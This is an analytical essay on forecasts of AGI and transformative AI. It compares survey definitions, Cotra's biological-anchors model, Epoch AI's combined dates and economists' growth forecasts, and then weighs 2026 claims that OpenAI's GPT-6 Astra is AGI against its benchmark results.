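Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance that Bostrom will have judged AGI to exist by about 2077, about 17 years after their date for the four tests. For the experts, the gap is about ten years. These gaps are better evidence than a comparison of separate surveys, because largely the same people answered both questions under the same conditions. They support the suspicion that a checkable list of tests is easier to satisfy than the idea of AGI it is meant to capture.

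The same line gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom will have recognised AGI by 2070, three times the 13% for AGI as a substitute for labor. A philosopher could reasonably recognise AGI long before it was cheap enough to replace everyone. But the later survey had no prizes or teamwork, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

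The wording also mattered within the later survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed with the statement that it will arise within 50 years, that is, by 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps, and people seem to need less conviction to tick "agree" than to write down a probability of 50%.

Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. Discussion brought the superforecasters' answers closer together, but the AI specialists' answers ended up three times as spread out as before.

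The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. AI specialists had given 21% and superforecasters 9% for MATH, a mathematics benchmark. For MMLU, the knowledge test on Metaculus's harder list, AI specialists had given 25% and superforecasters 7%.

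Superforecasters seem to have taken this into account. In 2022 they gave about a one-in-five chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and they expected slower progress than the experts did. In 2026 their forecast date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

### What a human verdict adds to the date

LEAP's definition sets precise thresholds, but nobody is going to test a machine on 90% of the tasks in every office job against the top 10% of the people who do it. Instead, the panel votes on whether the definition has been met, based on incomplete evidence. A vote is also harder to game than a list of tests, because a developer can more easily train a system to pass four known tests than fool several hundred specialists who can ask for more tests.

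The drawback is that panelists have to forecast one another as well as AI. Suppose that five panelists would become convinced in 2034, 2037, 2041, 2052 and never. A majority exists from 2041, when the third is convinced, so the last two don't affect the date. Someone who believes that a qualifying system will go on sale in 2038 should still answer 2041 if they expect their colleagues to take three more years to be convinced. A panel that is impressed by a new product may also vote too early.

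The institute would have to replace most of today's panel by 2065, the upper-quartile date. The new judges may have worked with capable machines all their lives, which could make them easier or harder to convince than today's experts. The problem is worse with a single judge. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100. Forecasters who gave a 75% chance by then must have assumed that he would still be alive or that someone would stand in for him, or else they treated the question as one about AGI and overlooked his role as judge.

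There is good evidence that people confuse forecasts of a panel's judgment with forecasts of the outcome itself. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, then estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

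Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. Another contributor, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. In a version of titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The panelist should therefore expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". That is also the best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as it did here. With absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

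If panelists had those views of their colleagues and answered the question correctly, an average of 23% would mean that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance, but if they misread the question and wrote down their own probability, it would mean 23%. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has admitted to misreading it. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded people what they were estimating.

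The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panelists. It also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question impossible to score, whereas votes can simply be counted. It added that even a stubborn panelist can usefully predict what the others will say. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, said its main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts most of this but would have asked the direct question as well, which seems right, since an opinion can be worth knowing even if no one can score it.

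Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario isn't slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Calling this scenario "slow" may have nudged people towards expecting more progress.

The AGI question is better designed because it asks for the probability of one event, a majority vote, rather than for a share of votes. But the 80% still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive this century but sees a four-in-five chance that the panel will recognise it would answer 80%, and so would someone who is certain that the panel would recognise AGI but sees a four-in-five chance that it will arrive.

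### Another crowd, twenty years earlier

A survey by the website AI Digest, which the AI Futures Project helped to run, shows how much forecasts depend on who answers. Around the start of 2025, it collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Almost three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, but four-fifths of those had five years' experience or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

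The organisations behind the survey disagree about which milestone its respondents were forecasting. The AI Futures Project limits HLMI to cognitive tasks. Epoch AI quotes the AI Impacts wording, in which machines do "every task" better and more cheaply, and notes that this seems to include robotics. Epoch AI's version is more likely to match what respondents read, because it is a quotation rather than a paraphrase. Under either version, the survey's bar is at least as high as LEAP's in most respects, because LEAP lets the machine fail at a tenth of the tasks and the survey doesn't. Epoch AI's version sets a much higher bar, since it adds physical work and a lower cost. Yet the survey's respondents expected HLMI 20 years earlier than LEAP's experts expected AGI. The definitions can't explain a difference in that direction. LEAP also requires a panel's vote, which could account for a few years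 of the gap, but most of the rest must come from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

It would help to know which crowd to believe, and the AI Digest survey allows a partial check, because respondents also predicted results for the end of 2025:

| | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
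| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, although many would have called the group excitable. The AI Futures Project notes that this would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. That inference is doubtful because respondents who gave later dates for HLMI predicted the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI found them slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

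The near tie counts against the criticism that people who forecast early dates overestimate what AI will do next. It can't show that the early dates are right, partly because one year of related benchmarks is a small test, but mainly because the two sides often agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Both can expect the same scores next year, but they disagree about whether a machine with those scores is close to doing a job, so a forecast of the scores can't distinguish between their views.

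Revenue bears more directly on that disagreement, since customers pay for work they find useful. The median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure, partly because the $4.7 billion baseline included a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. But many respondents had at most a tripling in mind, and even tripling the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

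## Forecasts of transformative AI, defined by its effects

Revenue measures how much people will pay for what AI does, which a benchmark score can't. Forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) go further and estimate when AI will change the world as much as farming or steam power did. Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to help the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, judge how important AI was as a cause. That judgement depended on the size of AI's effects rather than on a machine's resemblance to a human mind.

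### What would count as transformative

Karnofsky's short definition, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot to individual judgment. He therefore added a longer one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a change.
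- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system would pass the jobs test as soon as it could do the work, even if no employer used it. The test for AI scientists depends on hindsight, because people can credit a technology with a transformation only after it has happened. If governments banned a machine that could do most jobs, the machine would meet the long definition but not the short one.

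In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who come across the short definition imagine something too small. A "fourth industrial revolution", for example, usually means a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution dwarfed those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some mean an effect like electricity's and others mean something more drastic. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, on average, rated AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly above electricity's, so it has forecast transformative AI by that date if an effect like electricity's is enough.

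Economic growth gives a stricter test. World output grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of 23. Statisticians could measure that, but only after businesses had put AI to use on an enormous scale. Other forecasters look for an earlier sign, AI that automates research, which a laboratory could have years before growth statistics changed. Sarma and colleagues trace this version to a 2021 essay in which Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

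### The biological-anchors model

The best-known date for TAI, 2050, comes from a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the report's estimates as very much in flux. She estimated when a project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model". According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, this means a single model that, with many copies running, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

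Cotra chose computation partly because it is easy to measure, in arithmetic operations, and partly because it seemed to be the main constraint. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the methods only became competitive when there was enough computing power to run them.

The first step is to estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. No one had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. It isn't obvious what "training" a brain includes. It could mean one person's growing up or the whole of evolution, and those two estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion. Cotra spread her confidence over six possible comparisons, or "anchors", and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low:

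| Anchor | Comparison | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power and feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
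| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

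The "horizon" in the three neural-network anchors is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped. One sentence may be enough if the model's task is to judge whether a sentence is true, but if the task is to run a company, the results may take months to appear, so testing each change takes far more data and computation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the forecasting model.

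The second step is to forecast how much computation a project could afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Until one of these trends reaches its limit, together they multiply the effective amount of computation by about 2.5 each year.

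Combining the two steps gives the date. Suppose the largest project of 2025 could afford the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations, an invented round number. The medium-horizon anchor requires 30 million times as many. If the number a project could afford grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach that level after about 19 years, in 2044, or somewhat later once spending and prices approached their limits. By then, a project could also afford roughly what the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors require. Those three anchors have a combined weight of 30%, and adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 45%, so 2044 would be close to the median.

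Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the exact median of 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

This is the date by which someone could pay for the training. A company would still have to decide to spend the money, gather the data and make the training work, and any effect on economic growth would come later. Cotra thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation and other obstacles could delay it, and underestimated the probability by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

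The definition of TAI also has little influence on the result. The report defines TAI precisely in terms of world output, but according to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. A brain's computing power is a natural benchmark for human-level intelligence, but nothing in the calculation links it to a particular rate of economic growth. This may be why people often quote 2050 as a date for AGI, as Sarma and colleagues do.

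### From 2050 to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to 2040.

The first reason Cotra lists is a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that first made AI research ten times faster would cut that to one year. The lower bar also reduces the compute needed for training, since a model that writes and tests code can learn from quick feedback and may not need to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently.

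Some of the other changes were corrections to the original calculation. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates in her model, correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years, a quarter of the ten-year revision. She also expected commercial success to attract more research, and noted that AI had beaten forecasters' predictions on several benchmarks. She didn't estimate how many years each change accounted for, but someone who quotes 2050 and 2040 as evidence of faster progress is partly comparing forecasts of two different events.

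Cotra doesn't seem to have published a newer median for TAI. Her recent forecasts are about the length of tasks AI can complete. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that she put the doubling time for that length in early 2026 at half its average from 2019 to 2025. Her TAI date is presumably now earlier than 2040, so 2040 is not a reliable statement of her current view, and her forecasts about software are not enough to derive a new date.

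### How the inputs have fared

The blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox, who had compared the inputs of the model and a later version of it with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient.

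Effective computation therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. The expected rate is higher than the 2.5 in the example, presumably because Cotra assumed spending would rise faster before 2025. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. But later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, than on easy ones like this image-recognition task.

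Crox got a date of 2030 by putting his corrected inputs into the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. That addition alone had moved the median from 2053 to 2043, so the algorithms don't account for the whole change. A rough calculation without the addition still gives a similar date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the equivalent figure is about 10²⁹ in 2026, which is past the lifetime anchor but several hundred times below the short-horizon one. It reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2031.

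These dates depend on computation requirements that no one has tested. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised the model, discarded the anchors and used his own estimates. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. That shows the weights matter little, but the plausible anchor could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An error of that size would shift the date by only about three years at recent growth rates, compared with more than seven at Cotra's original rates.

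Recent growth may not last, however. Sarma and colleagues put the combined AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion in 2025, around 1% of American output. Cotra's limit was 1% for a single training run, so spending on one run can still grow, but it can't keep multiplying for decades unless AI makes the economy much larger.

### Epoch AI's table of dates

Epoch AI reviewed the best-known forecasts of TAI and AGI, with figures mostly from 2022, and divided them into those based on models and those based on judgment. Its staff then weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it.

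In one of the models, Davidson ignores how AI works and treats the history of the field since 1956 as a series of failed attempts. The model builds on Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, for the next year. The rule would have given AI a 50% chance in its first year, so Davidson starts with a much lower probability. Three other models estimate how many of the necessary insights researchers have had, when engineers could simulate a whole human brain, and when the world economy might next shift to faster growth.

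One of the judgments is a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. The forecast is for a machine passing an adversarial Turing test, in which it has to match a person from the top 5% who can consult experts.

| | Event | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | **2089** | |
| Biological anchors | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | 2052 | 0.50 |
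| Failed attempts | TAI | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Growth | A faster kind of economic growth, caused by AI | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | Researchers have all the necessary insights | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain simulation | A detailed simulation of a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Judgments** | | **2045** | |
| Samotsvety | An adversarial Turing test | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a list of tests | 2039 | 0.23 |
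| Cotra | TAI, with the lower bar of 2022 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | TAI | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2059 | 0.08 |

The 44-year gap between the two combined medians comes mostly from differences in method. Three models that extrapolate from history, with 47% of the weight between them, each put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at no more than 21%. Their low estimates also make the models' combined median sensitive to small changes in probability. The combined probability rises from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, about half a percentage point a year, so adding five points would make the median about nine years earlier. Epoch AI's staff disagreed about the weights by much more than it would take to add those five points, with one giving biological anchors 0.83 and another 0.42.

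Epoch AI labels every probability in the table "TAI/AGI" and warns that the forecasts concern "slightly different things", but the differences are larger than that. A machine could pass Samotsvety's test without affecting the economy, and a company could afford a training run but never start it.

Suppose two forecasters both expect a machine to pass a list of tests in 2035 and world growth to take off in 2055. If a reviewer asks one about the tests and the other about growth, a table of their answers will show a 20-year disagreement that doesn't exist. The average of their answers is 2045, a year in which neither forecaster expects either event.

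Epoch AI's table is a useful guide to who had forecast what. The combined medians are harder to use, because they are based on the assumption that AGI and a transformed economy will arrive within a few years of each other. Some forecasters expect that.

### Why TAI could come before AGI

Under Karnofsky's longer definition, TAI should arrive no later than AGI, because he thought any AGI would probably pass the jobs test. AI could also be transformative without many human abilities, if it were good enough in a few important fields. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technological progress enormously even if it couldn't comfort a child or repair a roof.

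Most forecasters who give early dates have AI research in mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, roughly double the previous estimate. Full automation is a higher bar than Cotra's, which requires AI to do only most of the work.

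The step from automated AI research to transformation is less certain. In a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader accepted that AI could find many small improvements to existing methods by trial and error, but doubted that these would add up to a new way of learning or to automated science. If the easy improvements run out first, AI research could be largely automated while the rest of the economy changes little. Davidson's model gives some support to the opposite view. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI in the model goes from slightly speeding up research to replacing researchers within a few years, because each partial success speeds up the next. But this result depends heavily on how easily AI can take over the remaining research tasks, which is what the reader doubted.

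### Why it could come long after

If the test is economic growth, the order can reverse. Sarma and colleagues use "economic skeptics" for people who may expect very capable AI soon but a transformed economy only in the 2040s or later. Their main example is the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology. On this view, factories and robots take time to build, companies have to reorganise before they benefit from new tools, and workers or voters may resist.

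The tasks that are slowest to automate can limit growth. Suppose that AI makes 60% of all work practically free, while the other 40% still needs people, and that the economy needs both kinds in the same proportions as before. Even if everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can only rise to 2.5 times its old level. If that rise took 20 years, it would lift annual growth from 3% to nearly 8%. That would be a large change, but far short of a tenfold acceleration to 30%, which would require AI to take over most of the remaining work too, or to invent ways of doing without it.

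How long adoption will take is uncertain. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and he suggests ten years as a rough median. Unlike earlier technologies, AI could also help with its own adoption by learning a company's procedures and doing the reorganising. He thinks superhuman AI may arrive before today's AI has finished spreading.

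Regulation could also delay AI. Another comment on Cotra's update points out that chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control, and that governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning. If rules delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that assume normal progress would have left out one of the most important factors. A reply argues that people won't demand such rules until it is too late. Cotra's 2020 model excluded outside interruptions, so its date isn't evidence for or against such a delay.

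### Forecasts of growth after AGI

Forecasters on Metaculus distinguish AGI from explosive growth. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%. At the median rate, which is more than twice the current one, the economy would double in just under ten years. Even the upper quartile is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

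Only 35 people answered, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI, so the figure is weak evidence about what the larger group believes. The forecasts listed beside it are also hard to reconcile with one another. 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Anyone who holds all of these views must expect even superintelligence to have a fairly modest effect on growth for several years, but it is more likely that different people answered the different questions.

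Economists expect much less growth than that, though their forecasts are for the United States, not the world. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of economists' views, compared them with those of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The survey included 69 economists and ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% growth a year, compared with about 2% in official and private medium-run forecasts.

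The economists expected modest growth even if AI advanced rapidly. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI in 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a good chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. This scenario is close to many definitions of AGI and includes physical work. Their median forecast for economic growth in that scenario was 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The last full decade in which the American economy grew faster than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001.

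They expected larger effects on work and wealth. In the same scenario, the share of adults in the labor force falls from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the drop due to AI, and the richest tenth owns 80% of the wealth. A forecaster who judged transformation by jobs or inequality might therefore say it had happened, while one who judged it by growth would not.

Economists explained their forecasts by citing the slow spread of electricity and computers, shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. This is a fair reason for doubt but not a strong one, since no economy has had machines that could replace most of its workers either. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

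Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. So even if everyone accepted the same date for AGI, their dates for growth-based TAI could still be decades apart.

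## AI systems of 2026 measured against definitions of AGI

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI had arrived, both referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

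Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way.

Huang had made a similar claim in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a test, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI already existed, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company's value depends heavily on luck and investors, but in September Huang gave no test at all. In his post, he credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).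 On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reports.

### Which tests Astra has taken

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found results for Astra itself on a range of benchmarks:

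| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
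| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% |

*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes a pattern in such scores, in which Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, but still often fails when the work is long and the goal vague. Command-line tasks don't fully fit this pattern, since a program can check most of them too. The percentages also don't show how Astra compares with people, because a score of 59% could be far above or far below a typical professional's.

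The society relies on results from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Astra can probably do whatever its predecessors did, but GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test only when instructed to play a persona, so that result doesn't necessarily apply to Astra as people normally use it.

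The society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Without a robot, Astra couldn't attempt some of the tests on the society's list, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

OpenAI has stronger models than Astra, which further complicates the comparison. Within days of the two statements, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. The society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's models. The same issue arises with Metaculus, which requires a single system.

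Astra also falls short of several definitions behind the forecasts. The AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus's harder question both require physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't, but it requires a system to outperform top professionals in every desk job. Astra is unlikely to meet that standard, since it completes fewer than half of the office workflows in a benchmark.

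### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most-discussed of Astra's results comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and the leading models of that spring scored very poorly. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

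ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its hidden reasoning. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

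Astra's results at different settings suggest that its main problem was losing its earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

The fairer score depends on what the test is for. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second harness gives a more natural comparison with humans. 吴 argues that 62.7% is closer to a measure of the model alone and 99.9% to a measure of a complete, specially optimised system. ARC Prize publishes both scores but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the standard harness. Astra does not yet meet that criterion, and Brockman's post that the benchmark "is now saturated" is true only for the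 second harness.

ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, which if anything favors the humans.

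Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether one counts moves or dollars. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more if they completed it, or $17.78 per completed game. Astra's cheapest run with the second harness cost $17,332. The run covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so each game cost at least $128, more than seven times the human price. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows five times. However, solving a set of puzzles is different from doing a job, and prices may fall quickly.

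ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

### Grades instead of a verdict

Some definitions avoid a single pass mark. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that, as the AGI Society puts it, separate the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs. A general system is one that reaches a given standard on most non-physical tasks, and there are five standards:

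| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT at the first level, emerging AGI, in 2023. If that level counts as AGI, "AGI has arrived" was already true three years before Huang wrote it. Most people who use the term probably mean at least the second level. Showing that Astra has reached it would take a broad comparison with skilled adults, which OpenAI's reported benchmarks don't provide.

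Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed a percentage. They define AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of intelligence tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use is worth 10 points. A system with 100 points is AGI. They scored two models:

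| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

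These scores are out of date. The project's website still showed only these two models in August 2026, and there seems to be no published score for Astra.

The totals are an unreliable basis for a forecast. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100 in early 2029. But GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4 in storing memories, retrieving them or speed, and at that pace those three abilities would never reach full marks. A system could also score 90 without being able to remember anything new from one day to the next, a serious weakness that would put off most employers.

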